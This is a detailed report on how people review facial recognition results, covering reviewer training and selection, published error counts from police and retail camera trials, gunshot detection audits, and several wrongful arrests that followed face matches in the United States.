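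That record measures only how well screeners find stored images. A new type of bomb may look like none of them. If the inserted pictures look artificial, screeners may also learn to spot the insertion instead of the weapon. Real threats are too rare for an airport to check its figures against them.

A police force could do something similar with face searches. It often holds two custody photographs of the same man, confirmed by fingerprints, and it can find lookalikes by removing every picture of him from a gallery and then searching it. The force could mix these known cases into reviewers' ordinary work and tell them the answers afterwards. With live cameras, it would have to make sure nobody approached a member of the public because of a test alert.

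Such tests might measure reviewers' skill more than they improve it. Carragher and colleagues note that in laboratory studies, immediate feedback on pairs of faces has improved performance only slightly, and only among the weakest participants. Working with a more accurate partner has had a similar effect. Feedback should be more useful to a guard who checks weapon alerts, because guns, like the objects in baggage, have recurring shapes that people can learn.

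### Choosing people who are already good

If training adds so little, an organisation may do better to select different people. White and colleagues recommended this for passport offices, where some officers made no errors on a test and others scored below 70 percent. Guessing would score 50 percent.

Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018) made the widest comparison of skilled groups in *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*. The groups included super-recognisers, who have an exceptional natural ability to recognise faces. Everyone rated the same 20 difficult pairs of faces, 12 of which showed the same person. As in the averaging study, the measure of accuracy is the area under the curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy.

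| Group | Number | Median accuracy | Share who beat 95 percent of students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forensic face examiners | 57 | 0.93 | 53% |
| Staff trained for quicker face comparisons | 30 | 0.87 | 36% |
| Super-recognisers | 13 | 0.83 | 46% |
| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 | 17% |
| Students | 31 | 0.68 | 5% (by definition) |

Four algorithms took the test as well. The oldest, from 2015, matched the typical student at 0.68, and the newest, from 2017, scored 0.96.

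The students were at a disadvantage because they took the test in one session, while everyone else had three months and could use software to enlarge and adjust the pictures. But fingerprint examiners, who also had three months and whose profession is careful comparison, scored far below the face examiners. Extra time and a methodical temperament therefore can't explain all of the face examiners' lead.

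The differences among the three groups of face specialists were small enough to be due to chance, but the differences within each group were large. Every specialist group had at least one member who did worse than the typical student, and every group except the students had at least one member who made no mistakes. A person's test score is therefore a better guide to their accuracy than their job title.

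A more recent comparison, *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, included a test with candidate lists like those in the passport experiment. Even the super-recognisers were right on only 76 percent of the lists, compared with 69 percent for examiners and 46 percent for students. There were only seven super-recognisers, so their lead over the examiners is uncertain, but their 30-point lead over the students is several times the gain from the six-minute slides on pairs.

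Examiners may be better at conveying doubt. Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, found that examiners used the whole range of a seven-point scale, whereas super-recognisers gave mostly confident answers. The examiners also agreed with one another more often. In the study by Phillips and colleagues, examiners were highly confident that two different people were the same person in 0.9 percent of different-person pairs, which is about four mistakes in total because each examiner saw only eight such pairs. When someone who uses the full scale answers "probably", a detective can take it as a warning that the pictures are inconclusive.

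### Problems with selection tests

Selection works only as well as the test used. Bate, Portch and Mestry (2021) point out in *When two fields collide* that researchers define and identify super-recognisers inconsistently. Some tests measure memory for faces, which only weakly predicts how well a person compares two photographs. A force that wants people to review candidate lists should test them on that task.

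Luck also affects any single score. Carragher and Hancock report correlations of 0.65 to 0.78 between people's first and second attempts at standard face-matching tests. If the spread of scores is the same both times, someone who beats the average by 10 points on the first attempt will beat it by about 6.5 to 8 points on the second. Most of the advantage is therefore real, but an office that hires on one test should expect its new staff to do somewhat worse than their scores suggest. A second test would reduce the problem and add little time, since participants finished the 80 pairs in about 11 minutes.

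The advantage shrinks further when the job differs from the test. *Upright and inverted unfamiliar face-matching tasks* (2025) points to low correlations between different tests of face matching and concludes that training on such tasks will mostly improve ability in very specific ways. The low correlations are also a reason to doubt that one test can identify the best people for every job.

A selection test's speed can matter as much as its precision. *XRIndex* describes a short test for choosing X-ray screeners. The 2012 London Olympics prompted the test, after the security firm G4S could not supply the staff it had promised and the organisers had to call on troops and police at short notice. A quick test might help an employer who has to recruit thousands of screeners for one summer, but it doesn't help a shop with one guard on duty, or patrol officers, who have to deal with matches whether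 or not they are good with faces.

### Whether examiners are trained or born

Forensic examiners have had far more training than passport reviewers, but they may also have been better at comparing faces before they were trained. Some agencies select them for ability, and people who enjoy comparing faces are more likely to apply. The 20-point lead that specialist examiners had over other passport staff could come from training or from existing ability.

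Two findings suggest that training plays some part. Examiners lose less accuracy than other people when faces are upside down, and their ratings of single features better predict whether two pictures show the same person. Towler and colleagues take this as a sign that examiners have learned a different method from the one people use to recognise friends. They also estimate that their slides, which produced a 6 percent gain, account for about half of the 14 percent advantage that examiners had in an earlier study. That estimate is rough because the two figures come from different experiments, and examiners may not have improved in the same way as beginners who took one lesson.

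The three-day police class produced neither of these signs of expertise. If examiners do acquire them at work, they probably do so through parts of the job that a short course leaves out, such as years of mentoring by a senior colleague who explains each mistake. To find out, researchers would have to test recruits before training and follow them for several years. Meanwhile, an agency can test applicants, train the best and test them again.

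### Scores, suggestions and police procedure

None of the four kinds of training has good evidence from police work. The short lesson on ears and marks comes closest, but it improved the performance of untrained people who mostly had clear photographs. The guidelines that many agencies follow also recommend teaching about automated systems and legal issues, but the course evaluation by Towler and colleagues measured only how well people compared faces.

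The closest evidence on training people to interpret scores is discouraging. In the experiments with masks, people who knew how accurate the software was accepted almost as many of the false pairs that it labelled "same" as people who did not know. But they had only seen an accuracy figure and had not taken a course. Researchers could test a course by giving trained and untrained detectives the same candidate lists, leaving the offender out of some of them, and asking how likely each candidate was to be the offender. Trained detectives should give lower estimates when the gallery probably does not contain the offender, even if the top score is 93.

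Training people to resist the software has somewhat better support. In flight simulators, a lesson about automation bias reduced errors of commission in the crews that Skitka and colleagues tested. But in the experiments with labelled pairs of faces, the labels still swayed students who were told to ignore them.

Researchers have hardly tested training in procedure, although it may be the easiest of the four to teach, because an officer does not need to be unusually good at recognizing faces to learn that a match is only a lead, or that she must look for an alibi before she asks for a warrant. A written exam at the end of a course would not show whether she does so on a busy day. A police force could test this with old case files in which it already knows who committed the crime. Half of a group of detectives would take the course, all of them would receive a file with a face match in it,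 and the force would count how many in each half asked for phone or work records before they proposed an arrest. Some files should contain a wrong match, and the detectives should work on the files weeks after the course, when they have had time to forget it.

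## Counts of alerts, checks and errors in deployed systems

Few police forces have run tests like that, but several publish how many alerts from their live cameras were wrong and, in a few places, how many of those wrong alerts officers acted on.

### Western Australia's 2026 trial

The Western Australia Police Force used live facial recognition cameras on or near marked police vehicles from 22 June to 31 October 2026. In 100 deployments at 43 places, the cameras scanned 1,380,882 faces and sent 292 alerts, of which 9 were wrong, according to the force's web page *Live Facial Recognition Technology*. The force gives its error rate as 0.00065 percent, which is the number of wrong alerts divided by the number of faces scanned. Of the alerts, 3.1 percent were wrong.

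Both rates were higher three months into the trial, when Qazinform's *Facial recognition trial leads to 79 arrests in Western Australia* reported 905,117 faces scanned and 209 alerts, 8 of them wrong. The wrong alerts amounted to 0.0009 percent of faces and 3.8 percent of alerts. Only one of the next 83 alerts was wrong, but the numbers are so small that the improvement may be due to chance.

A shopper has about a 1 in 153,000 chance of being mistaken for someone on the list each time she walks past the camera. An officer who has received an alert needs the error rate per alert, which was about 1 in 32. The 1.38 million faces that raised no alert don't make the alert he received any more reliable.

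British Transport Police scanned more than 500,000 faces in London railway stations between February and July 2026 and received one alert, which was false, according to Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*. The trial's error rate per alert was therefore 100 percent, although its error rate per face scanned was lower than Western Australia's.

| Police force | Faces | Alerts | Wrong alerts | Share of faces | Share of alerts |
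|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Australia, 2026 | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 0.00065% | 3.1% |
| British Transport Police, 2026 | over 500,000 | 1 | 1 | about 0.0002% | 100% |
| Essex Police, 2023–2025 | 383,356 | 61 | 1 | 0.0003% | 1.6% |

The Essex figures come from Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers* (2025), which reports an overall accuracy of 99.9997 percent. Nearly all of that accuracy comes from correctly ignoring people who were not on the watchlist. If the 60 correct alerts were the only times someone on the watchlist passed the camera, a system that never sent an alert would still have been 99.98 percent accurate.

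The Western Australian police's figure of 1.38 million faces is a count of scans, so a commuter who passed the van on five mornings probably counts as five faces. Biometric Update's *Western Australia live facial recognition trial results* compares the figure with the state's population of about 3.1 million and arrives at 45 percent, which is easy to misread as the share of residents scanned.

The number of alerts depends on the watchlist and the crowd as well as the software. At the Perth Royal Show, the cameras sent one alert for every 15,000 faces, compared with one for every 4,200 at the trial's other deployments. In *Can police facial recognition regulation bring meaningful reform to biometric surveillance?*, Fraser Sampson, a former UK surveillance camera commissioner who is now a director of the facial recognition company Facewatch, argues that Western Australia's total reflects its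 watchlists more than the technology. He is right, and the same caution applies to the railway trial. Its software made fewer false alerts per face than Western Australia's, so the poor result came from a lack of true alerts, either because almost nobody on the watchlist walked past the cameras or because the software missed those who did.

### What the officers' check could add in Perth

The Western Australia Police Force's *Equality Impact Assessment* (2026) required both a trained operator and an officer on the street to confirm every alert before anyone acted on it. They had few errors to find, because the cameras produced 21 alerts per 100,000 faces and fewer than one of those was false. The earlier example of a live camera assumed a similar rate of 19 alerts per 100,000 faces, but with about 10 of them false.

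When alerts are this reliable, a cautious reviewer can reject far more true alerts than false ones. The reviewer in the earlier example passed 70 percent of true alerts and 20 percent of false ones. If she had checked all 292 alerts in Western Australia, she would have spared about seven innocent people a stop and let about 85 people on the watchlist go.

Officers in that position have good reason to approach almost everyone the system flags and check the match by asking who they are. A driving licence or a bank card corroborates the answer. The stop may be short, but the innocent person has to satisfy the police that he is somebody else.

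It is hard to tell whether Western Australia's officers worked this way. They made 122 arrests, spoke to 146 registered sex offenders and identified 10 people for welfare checks. These 278 outcomes nearly match the 283 correct alerts, which suggests that officers dismissed very few, though the categories may overlap. Biometric Update's *Western Australia’s LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks, limited consultation* lists 42 outcomes for the first week, when there were 33 alerts, so either some people appear in more than one category or some arrests did not come from alerts. The article also reports 19 arrests that week, whereas Mould's *Facial recognition trial targets Swan* (2026) reports 18 apprehensions.

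The force's summary does not include how many of the nine wrongly flagged people were stopped. That number would show whether the two checks caught any errors. The Western Australia Police Force's *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2025) listed "unlawful engagement due to false alerts" among the possible consequences of the trial, and the equality assessment included a commitment that reviews would look for automation bias. A review can hardly assess automation bias without comparing how officers responded to wrong alerts and to correct ones.

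### London's early trials

Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex made that comparison possible for London in their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2019). They attended six of the early trials and tracked each alert from the operator's screen to any response on the street.

| What happened to the alert | Number |
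|---|---|
| Operators rejected it | 16 |
| Officers tried to stop the person but lost him or her in the crowd | 4 |
| Officers stopped the person, and the match was wrong | 14 |
| Officers stopped the person, and the match was right | 8 |
| Total | 42 |

In the London study that Green cited as evidence of poor oversight, police acted on 26 alerts, 8 of which proved correct. Fussey and Murray observed a presumption in favour of intervening, meaning officers tended to treat an alert as a reason to stop someone unless the operator saw a clear reason not to.

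Review removed some errors. If all 16 rejected alerts were false, which is the assumption most favourable to the operators, the share of correct alerts rose from 21 percent before the check to 36 percent after it, leaving out the four people who disappeared. On the same assumption, the operators passed 14 of 30 false alerts, or 47 percent. The untrained volunteers tested by Edakoth and colleagues passed no more than 21 percent, but they had sharp photographs and no crowd to contend with. If any of the 16 rejected alerts were true, the operators did worse than this, because they also let wanted people go.

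The Metropolitan Police disputed the study's findings, largely over the choice of denominator. The force measured errors against the number of faces scanned and put its own error rate at about 1 in 1,000.

At the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, 2,554 of South Wales Police's 2,632 facial recognition alerts (97 percent) were wrong, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition cost, false alerts for Wales police falling over time* (2025). Earlier reports gave 2,297 wrong alerts out of 2,470 (93 percent) for the same match.

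### London now

The software has improved much since then, and police forces use stricter thresholds. South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition*, which draws on the Met's deployment records, reports that the share of alerts that were false fell from 87.5 percent in 2020 to 0.56 percent in 2025.

The Metropolitan Police's latest annual report covers the year to September 2025, when live facial recognition cameras scanned more than three million faces and led to 962 arrests. The force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) says that ten people set off false alerts. Officers did not stop four of them, spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each, and arrested none. The count excludes Shaun Thompson, whom officers stopped after a false alert in February 2024, before the period began.

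Officers stopped six of the ten people wrongly flagged, a higher proportion than the 14 out of 30 in the early trials. Ten cases are too few to show that officers have become worse at checking, and today's false alerts probably involve closer lookalikes. But the figures give no evidence that officers have become better at it either. London has far fewer wrongful stops per face scanned than in 2019 because the system produces far fewer false alerts, and the officers' check has made little measurable contribution. Review may not have prevented all four of the other stops, since some of those people could have walked away before officers reached them.

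Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The Met replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether it is significant depends on who walked past the cameras. If false alerts fell on passers-by at random, eight or more of the ten would be Black about 5 percent of the time if half the passers-by were Black, and about 0.3 percent of the time if a third were. The watchlist matters too, since a list with many Black faces will produce more lookalikes among Black passers-by. That might explain an imbalance, but the effect on the people stopped would be the same. To rule out bias, a force has to publish the make-up of both the crowd and the watchlist, and record more than ten errors.

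More recent London figures are less complete. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* reports 12 false alerts from more than three million faces "last year". South East Londoner reports more than 3.5 million faces and 1,010 arrests for 2025, while Biometric Update's article on the rail trial reports 4.2 million faces and more than 1,100 arrests for "last year". The three sources may cover different twelve-month periods.

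### Searches after a crime

Much less is known about searches that start from a picture of an unknown offender. Police in Britain run more than 25,000 such searches a month on the national database, according to Home Office figures quoted in *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review. That figure does not show how many searches produced a candidate whom a reviewer accepted, how many of those candidates were innocent, or how many innocent people police questioned or arrested.

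Police forces do not record how they use these searches, so a person could become a suspect without any documented reason, according to a summary of a November 2026 police inspectorate report by Big Brother Watch, a British group that campaigns against surveillance. The group is a party to the debate, but forces could easily disprove its claim by producing the records.

Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* reports that the UK government has acknowledged keeping no central record of arrests or convictions that result from live facial recognition cameras. According to the same article, the Met had not published a 2026 edition of its annual report.

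Live cameras are probably safer than searches that return a candidate list, which makes the imbalance unfortunate. A person stopped by an officer beside a camera van can show identification on the spot. Someone a detective picks from a candidate list may not learn of the search until police arrive with a warrant. Identification will not help him then, because the police already have his name right, and he has to show that he did not commit the crime.

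### Two shop workers who must agree

New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner examined a much larger set of scans in a 2025 inquiry. Foodstuffs North Island, a grocery co-operative, had tried live facial recognition in 25 supermarkets in 2024 to identify people it had banned or staff had reported for violent or other harmful behaviour. Cameras scanned about 226 million faces. New Zealand has about five million people, so the cameras must have scanned regular customers many times. The system sent 1,742 alerts. Two trained staff members had to agree on a match before anyone acted on it, and they confirmed 1,208 of the alerts.

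The other 534 alerts, or 31 percent, went unconfirmed. They amount to about 0.0002 percent of faces, the same as the rate in London's railway stations. If most of them were wrong, the check caught far more errors in these shops than it could have in Perth. However, some may have identified the right person and gone unconfirmed only because the picture was poor or the customer had left.

"Confirmed" also has a weaker meaning here than in a police stop, because it means only that two employees thought the pictures showed the same person. Despite the two-person rule, staff wrongly confronted at least one customer, a woman in Rotorua, and the company blamed human error.

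To find out what the second employee adds, a shop would have to count the alerts on which the two employees disagreed. If the second almost never overrules the first, either the first is very accurate or the second is agreeing out of habit. The shop could find out which by using test alerts with known answers.

### Listening to gunshots

In New York City, staff at the company behind ShotSpotter, a gunshot detection system, review each sound the software classifies as gunfire before the NYPD receives an alert. The city's comptroller, its chief financial officer, examined the results in *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight of Its Agreement with ShotSpotter Inc.* (2024).

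In June 2023, officers responded to 940 alerts. They confirmed a shooting in 122 cases (13 percent) and decided that 47 alerts (5 percent) were unfounded. In the remaining 771 cases (82 percent), they could not establish whether anyone had fired a gun. In the other months the comptroller sampled, the share of confirmed shootings ranged from 8 to 20 percent.

Quoting the 13 percent as the system's accuracy treats every unconfirmed alert as an error. Real gunfire may go unconfirmed because the gunman picked up his cartridge cases or used a revolver, which does not eject them, or because witnesses preferred not to talk to the police. The share of correct alerts could therefore be anywhere from 13 to 95 percent. Police can usually resolve a face recognition alert by finding out who the person is, but an officer who arrives at an empty street learns very little about the sound that triggered a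 gunshot alert.

ShotSpotter nonetheless met its contractual target of 90 percent in almost every borough, because the target measured only how well the system avoided missing shootings. Since false alarms don't count against the company under that measure, it has good reason to report doubtful sounds, and its listeners may be acting sensibly when they let through a firework.

The audit's figures also cover only the alerts that the listeners passed, so they can't show how many fireworks and car backfires the listeners had already removed. If the listeners discard nine false sounds for every one they pass, they may be saving the police thousands of wasted journeys. To measure this, an auditor would also need the discarded recordings and evidence of what made each sound.

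### Errors that never reach the count

A face alert is recorded as wrong only if somebody discovers or decides that it was. The College of Policing's definition of a "true" alert rests on the officers' own judgement, so any mistake they make carries over into the count of errors. If an operator rejects a true match, the wanted man walks away and the force may record a false alert. That would make the software look less accurate and leave no record of the operator's mistake.

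The opposite error, confirming a false match, is less likely to go unnoticed on the street, because an innocent person usually says they have been misidentified. But a shop that refuses entry to the wrong customer may never learn of the mistake if he goes home embarrassed and doesn't complain, and its records will then show a confirmed match.

Alert counts also omit the people on the watchlist whom the software failed to recognise. Western Australia's nine errors are all false alerts, and nobody knows how many of the about 4,000 people on its list passed the cameras unnoticed. A force can estimate this number only by putting people whose movements it knows, such as its own staff, on the list and having them walk past the cameras.

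A correct alert can still lead to an unjustified stop. If the system correctly identifies a man whose warrant has lapsed, the match still counts as a success. A correct alert also does not mean that the police wanted to arrest the person. Big Brother Watch (2025) criticised the Met because most of the people its cameras flagged were not wanted for arrest. In Western Australia, about half of the correct alerts concerned registered sex offenders, whom police may flag to check that they are obeying court orders. Whether those stops are worthwhile depends on who should be on the watchlist, which accuracy figures do not measure.

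Most of these numbers also come from the organisation that runs the cameras, which decides what counts as an error and usually holds the only evidence. The numbers may still be accurate, and the Met has published errors that embarrassed it. In Western Australia, the privacy regulator had no formal part in designing the trial, and the police will evaluate it themselves. Their privacy assessment had also promised independent audits, which would be more persuasive if the auditors could see alerts that officers dismissed.

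### What a public record should contain

The Home Office report *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* (2026) covers a small trial at the Welsh port of Holyhead. It lists the size of the watchlist, the threshold, the number of cameras and the number of faces seen. It also divides alerts into correct and incorrect and records how many of each led to an intervention, which are the counts needed to judge how well officers check alerts. Their checking could not be assessed at Holyhead, because one three-day deployment scanned 2,038 faces without an alert. At Western Australia's false-alert rate, a camera would have to scan about 75 times as many faces to produce one false alert.

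Eurasia Review's article proposes that police report false alerts against both scans and alerts, the interventions that follow, and any serious errors discovered later. Combined with the Holyhead columns, a useful record for live cameras would give:

- faces scanned, with a note that one person may count several times
- the size and make-up of the watchlist, and the threshold
- alerts that the operator rejected, and alerts that the officer on the street rejected
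- people whom officers lost in the crowd, separately from those they chose not to stop
- stops, their length, and what an identity check then showed
- the share of known test subjects whom the system missed
- arrests, charges, and cases that collapsed because police had the wrong person

For searches after a crime, a police force would record how many searches it ran, how often a reviewer rejected the whole candidate list, how many names went to a detective, and what other evidence the detective had before an arrest. Without the last item, a supervisor could not tell whether officers had corroborated a match or only looked at it again.

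Someone outside the force should re-examine a sample of the alerts that its officers dismissed, because officers' mistakes on these are the least likely to come to light. Privacy rules make this difficult. British Transport Police delete alert images within 24 hours, which protects people whom the system wrongly flagged but also destroys the evidence needed to check the officer's judgement. An auditor could work beside the operators on a few randomly chosen days and record a separate judgement of each alert before the images are deleted.

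## Arrests and stops that followed a wrong facial recognition result

A wrong result from a search after a crime may not be discovered until long after police have acted on it. Most of what the public knows about these errors comes from people who learned, sometimes years after their arrest, that a face search had led police to them. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a campaign group that represents several of them, knows of 15 wrongful arrests in the United States since 2019, according to its *First Amended Complaint* (2026) in the Dillon case. Much of the detail about these arrests comes from lawsuits that no court has yet decided, and the police dispute parts of it.

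### Two line-ups in Detroit

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 after a facial recognition search that returned 243 candidates. Argueta and colleagues report that an examiner for the Michigan State Police reviewed the list and chose the ninth face, which was Williams's. A witness then picked him from a line-up, and police held him for about 30 hours.

At least 242 of the 243 candidates had to be the wrong person. The examiner chose Williams even though the software had ranked eight people above him. This human judgement was wrong, as many were in the experiments with long lists. A detective who receives only a name can't see how long the list was or where the person ranked on it. If the investigators in Detroit had considered both, they would have had reason to look for other evidence before showing anyone Williams's photograph.

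Green noted that Detroit's police chief blamed the software's users after a wrongful arrest in the city. Detroit later settled Williams's lawsuit and agreed to stop officers from seeking a warrant based only on a face search and a line-up.

Before that settlement, in February 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff. A search with a still from surveillance video had returned an old booking photograph of her. For the line-up, police had used a different picture, an old driver's licence photograph, although a newer one existed, and the victim picked her. According to Argueta and colleagues, Woodruff was eight months pregnant at the time of the crime, but the victim's description of the offender did not mention a pregnancy. The case against her was dismissed.

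Using a different photograph from the one the software matched can help, because two people can look alike in one picture and quite different in another. But the new photograph should show the suspect as she looked at the time of the crime. In this case even a new licence photograph would not have been enough, since it shows only the head and shoulders. Police needed to find out whether Woodruff was pregnant and ask the victim whether the offender was, because those answers do not depend on how alike two faces look.

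### Robert Dillon's 93 percent match

Late one evening in November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, repeatedly asked a girl under twelve to leave with him. A police officer used his phone to photograph the restaurant's camera footage as it played on a screen, and the ACLU believes police later ran a facial recognition search on those photographs instead of a copy of the video. The man's face was partly in shadow and turned away from the camera.

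A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran the search and emailed the result to the investigating officer, who worked for a separate agency. The officer noted a 93 percent match to Robert Dillon, a crabber in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away. The ACLU believes that the sergeant did not tell the officer how many candidates the software had returned, what the others had scored or how poor the picture was, and nothing suggests that the officer asked.

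The officer called Dillon the same day. Dillon told him that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach, though he had passed the exit on the highway, and that a scar from skin cancer ran from his hairline to his nose. The officer could have checked the original video for the scar, but according to the ACLU, he never did, and he left the call out of the case file.

Over the next month, police obtained an identification from the restaurant's manager, who picked Dillon from six photographs and wrote that she was "100% percent sure". But they also found that number-plate readers had not recorded either of his vehicles anywhere in the county on the day of the incident, the day before or the day after.

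The empty plate search was weak evidence that Dillon had not been there. If the readers would have caught a visitor's car on half of such trips, an empty result would only halve the odds that he had. The manager had also told police that the man was a regular customer, which was more damaging to the case because Dillon lived 300 miles away and was very unlikely to be a regular there.

Police may have trusted her choice because she had seen the customer several times, which should make her a better witness than someone who glimpsed him once. But two months had passed. The officer who ran the line-up showed her the photographs one by one and then all together, which made it easier to pick the closest likeness, and nobody showed them to the girl.

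The application for an arrest warrant included the 93 percent figure and the manager's choice. According to the ACLU, it omitted the plate search, the phone call, the distance and the remark about a regular customer. The judge who signed the warrant therefore could not weigh the evidence against the match.

Police also had better ways to find the offender. He had not ordered at the counter, so the ACLU infers that he used the restaurant's app or website, which would normally have left a phone number, an email address or a payment record. Older footage of a regular customer might also have shown his face clearly. The ACLU alleges that police looked for neither the order records nor the older footage, and that the case file has no entries between 19 January and 31 July 2024. Following these leads could have cleared Dillon and might have identified the man who approached the girl.

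A deputy from Dillon's county arrested him at home in August 2024. When Dillon and his wife protested, the deputy replied, "This isn't our investigation, it's all Jacksonville." Dillon spent the night in jail, then paid $1,500 and pledged the title to his truck to get out. He could not work for about a month. Prosecutors dropped the charges 59 days after the arrest.

### The sheriff's office that runs Florida's system

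Three agencies have responded to the case, and each places the responsibility elsewhere. The Jacksonville Beach police said they submit all warrant requests to the State Attorney's Office, which decides whether to proceed. The Jacksonville sheriff, T.K. Waters, whose sergeant ran the search, said he would probably throw an officer out of his office for offering a facial recognition hit as probable cause, the legal grounds for an arrest.

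The third agency is the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs the Face Analysis Comparison and Examination System (FACES), used by police throughout Florida. In 2022 it held more than 38.5 million images, and at least 196 agencies had access. It now holds about 15 million police and 25 million driver's licence photographs and serves 221 local, state and federal agencies, according to Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*. The combined total is roughly the size of the gallery in the earlier example, in which a search produced about 40 lookalikes for one offender.

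Pinellas blames the wrongful arrest on "a people problem". It says that its results are never "matches" and that an officer must find probable cause independently. Biometric Update's *US police facial recognition pioneer blames user error for wrongful arrest* reports that Pinellas also cites an agreement requiring the Jacksonville Beach police to send officers for training before using the system.

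The agreement may not have covered the person who most needed the training. By the ACLU's account, the investigating officer did not run the search but received a name and a percentage from someone who had. A rule that covers only people who operate the software does not help a detective who has to decide what "93%" in an email means. Under his department's written policy, officers were to rely on the agency's "own identity determination", but the policy did not explain what that required. The ACLU argues that an officer could reasonably have thought a line-up was enough.

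The Pinellas system may not have produced the match. Dillon originally sued the Pinellas sheriff's office as well, but his amended complaint leaves the office out and does not identify the program that the Jacksonville sergeant used.

Nathan Freed Wessler, a lawyer at the ACLU, also blames a lack of technical safeguards against poor pictures, according to WUSF's *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful arrest* (2026). Pinellas responds that it had proper safeguards and that liability rests solely with the officer. Unlike training, an automatic quality check works even if the officer hasn't taken the course. But it would also block some useful searches, since software sometimes ranks the right person fairly high even with a heavily blurred photograph. A system could instead accept the picture and attach a warning to the result for everyone who receives it.

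### Jalil Richardson's time cards

Sheriff Waters's office later had a man arrested on little more than a facial recognition match and a line-up. In April 2025, a man in Jacksonville bought a car from someone he met in a grocery store car park and then learned it was stolen. Investigators ran a face search on surveillance footage, and the software returned Jalil Richardson as an 85 percent match, according to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him*.

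Richardson lived in Charlotte, North Carolina, 400 miles from Jacksonville, and time cards showed he was at work when the seller was in Jacksonville. Police held him for 33 days in North Carolina and another 53 in Florida. Prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026. By then he had lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children.

The sheriff's office replied that its detectives use all available resources and that it would be wrong to assume facial recognition was the deciding factor. But the only other step Reason could identify was a line-up, which investigators showed to the buyer and his brother. The buyer had at least met the seller, so he was a better witness than someone who had only watched a video. His brother's view adds less than it seems to, because a close lookalike who fools one witness is likely to fool another.

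Time cards are some of the best corroboration available, because an employer produces them for its own reasons before anyone knows they will matter. Richardson says nobody contacted him before the warrant to ask whether he had been in Florida. Calls to him and his employer might have spared him 86 days in jail.

Biometric Update's article on the Jacksonville police cites a local television report that a deputy used the software to compare the man in the footage with a fake Georgia identity card from the sale. The report does not establish whether the card carried a stolen photograph of Richardson. If it did, the software could have correctly identified the person pictured on the card even though the police were wrong about who the seller was.

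### When the search finds the right face

The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office arrested another man, a 38-year-old assistant supermarket manager, after a wrong facial recognition result. An undercover officer had been exchanging messages on Skout, a dating app, with someone who believed he was writing to a 13-year-old girl and who sent two photographs. Police searched for the photographs in the Florida facial recognition system, which returned the assistant manager as a match.

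The photographs were of the manager, but the account belonged to a known sex offender who had copied them from the manager's Facebook page. Police arrested the manager based on the match. After he posted bail, a court ordered him to live apart from his two children, one of them a baby. The Florida Trib, which interviewed him, has withheld his name because he fears he would not find work again.

The software matched the man correctly, although Biometric Update groups the case with false matches. The search would count as a success in an accuracy test. A reviewer who compared the pictures would have been right to conclude that they showed the same man, and a forensic examiner would have been more certain. A sharper photograph, a stricter threshold or a second reviewer who didn't know the first one's answer would also have strengthened the case against him. These safeguards test whether two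 pictures show the same person, not whether that person committed the crime.

A security camera records whoever is standing in front of it, so asking who is in the picture is nearly the same as asking who committed the offense. When the offender supplies the picture, it may show someone else. If, for example, three in ten men who send such messages use somebody else's photograph, even a face match that is certain to be correct would leave a 30 percent chance that the man in the picture had nothing to do with the messages.

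Only corroborating evidence of who controlled the account could have protected the manager, such as the phone number or email address behind it, or the internet connection it used. An alibi would have helped him less than it helped Richardson, because a person can send messages from work. The undercover officer could also have asked the sender for a new photograph in a particular pose, which someone with only two stolen pictures would have struggled to provide.

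### Angela Lipps and the fake identity card

Police in Fargo, North Dakota, also overlooked the possibility that the person using a picture may not be the person in it. In April and May 2025, a woman used stolen identities and fake cards to take money from banks in the area. Police in neighbouring West Fargo, investigating a similar case, ran the photograph on a fake card through Clearview AI's software. It returned a social media picture of Angela Lipps, who lived about 1,200 miles away in Tennessee.

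West Fargo police passed the name to Fargo's detectives, who wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also searched with surveillance pictures of the thief. Dave Zibolski, then Fargo's police chief, explained the mistake in MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026), noting that a person who uses a fake card is not necessarily the person pictured on it. It is unclear whether the card carried Lipps's own photograph or a lookalike's.

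Lipps's lawyer says an officer reviewed the facial recognition result by looking at Lipps's social media pages and judged her a sufficient match, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Tennessee grandmother jailed after AI facial recognition misidentifies her in fraud case*. In her lawsuit, Lipps claims that she has a neck tattoo and that the woman in the bank's footage did not.

US Marshals arrested Lipps on 14 July 2025 while she was babysitting. She spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail before officers took her to North Dakota, where her lawyer produced bank records supporting her account that she was in Tennessee during the thefts. The court dismissed the charges on 24 December, 163 days after the arrest. The match does not account for all of that time, because part of her detention in Tennessee also involved unrelated probation violations, as Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition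 lead seeks $10 million* points out. She says she lost her home, car and belongings while in jail.

West Fargo's police had the same lead but did not ask prosecutors to charge her, because they lacked the evidence to charge anyone. It is rare to be able to compare how two police departments handled the same result, though this comparison is imperfect because West Fargo was deciding about a theft in its own city and may have had different evidence. Still, it shows that the software's result did not make the arrest inevitable.

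Fargo's police first said they had used the right safeguards. A week later, in March 2026, Zibolski admitted errors and apologised for the damage to public trust, though not to Lipps, because the investigation was still open. He promised training and barred his detectives from using other police departments' face searches. That ban would not have prevented the mistake if Fargo had sent the same fake card to the state's system. A rule that every result must identify the picture it was based on would have addressed the mistake more directly.

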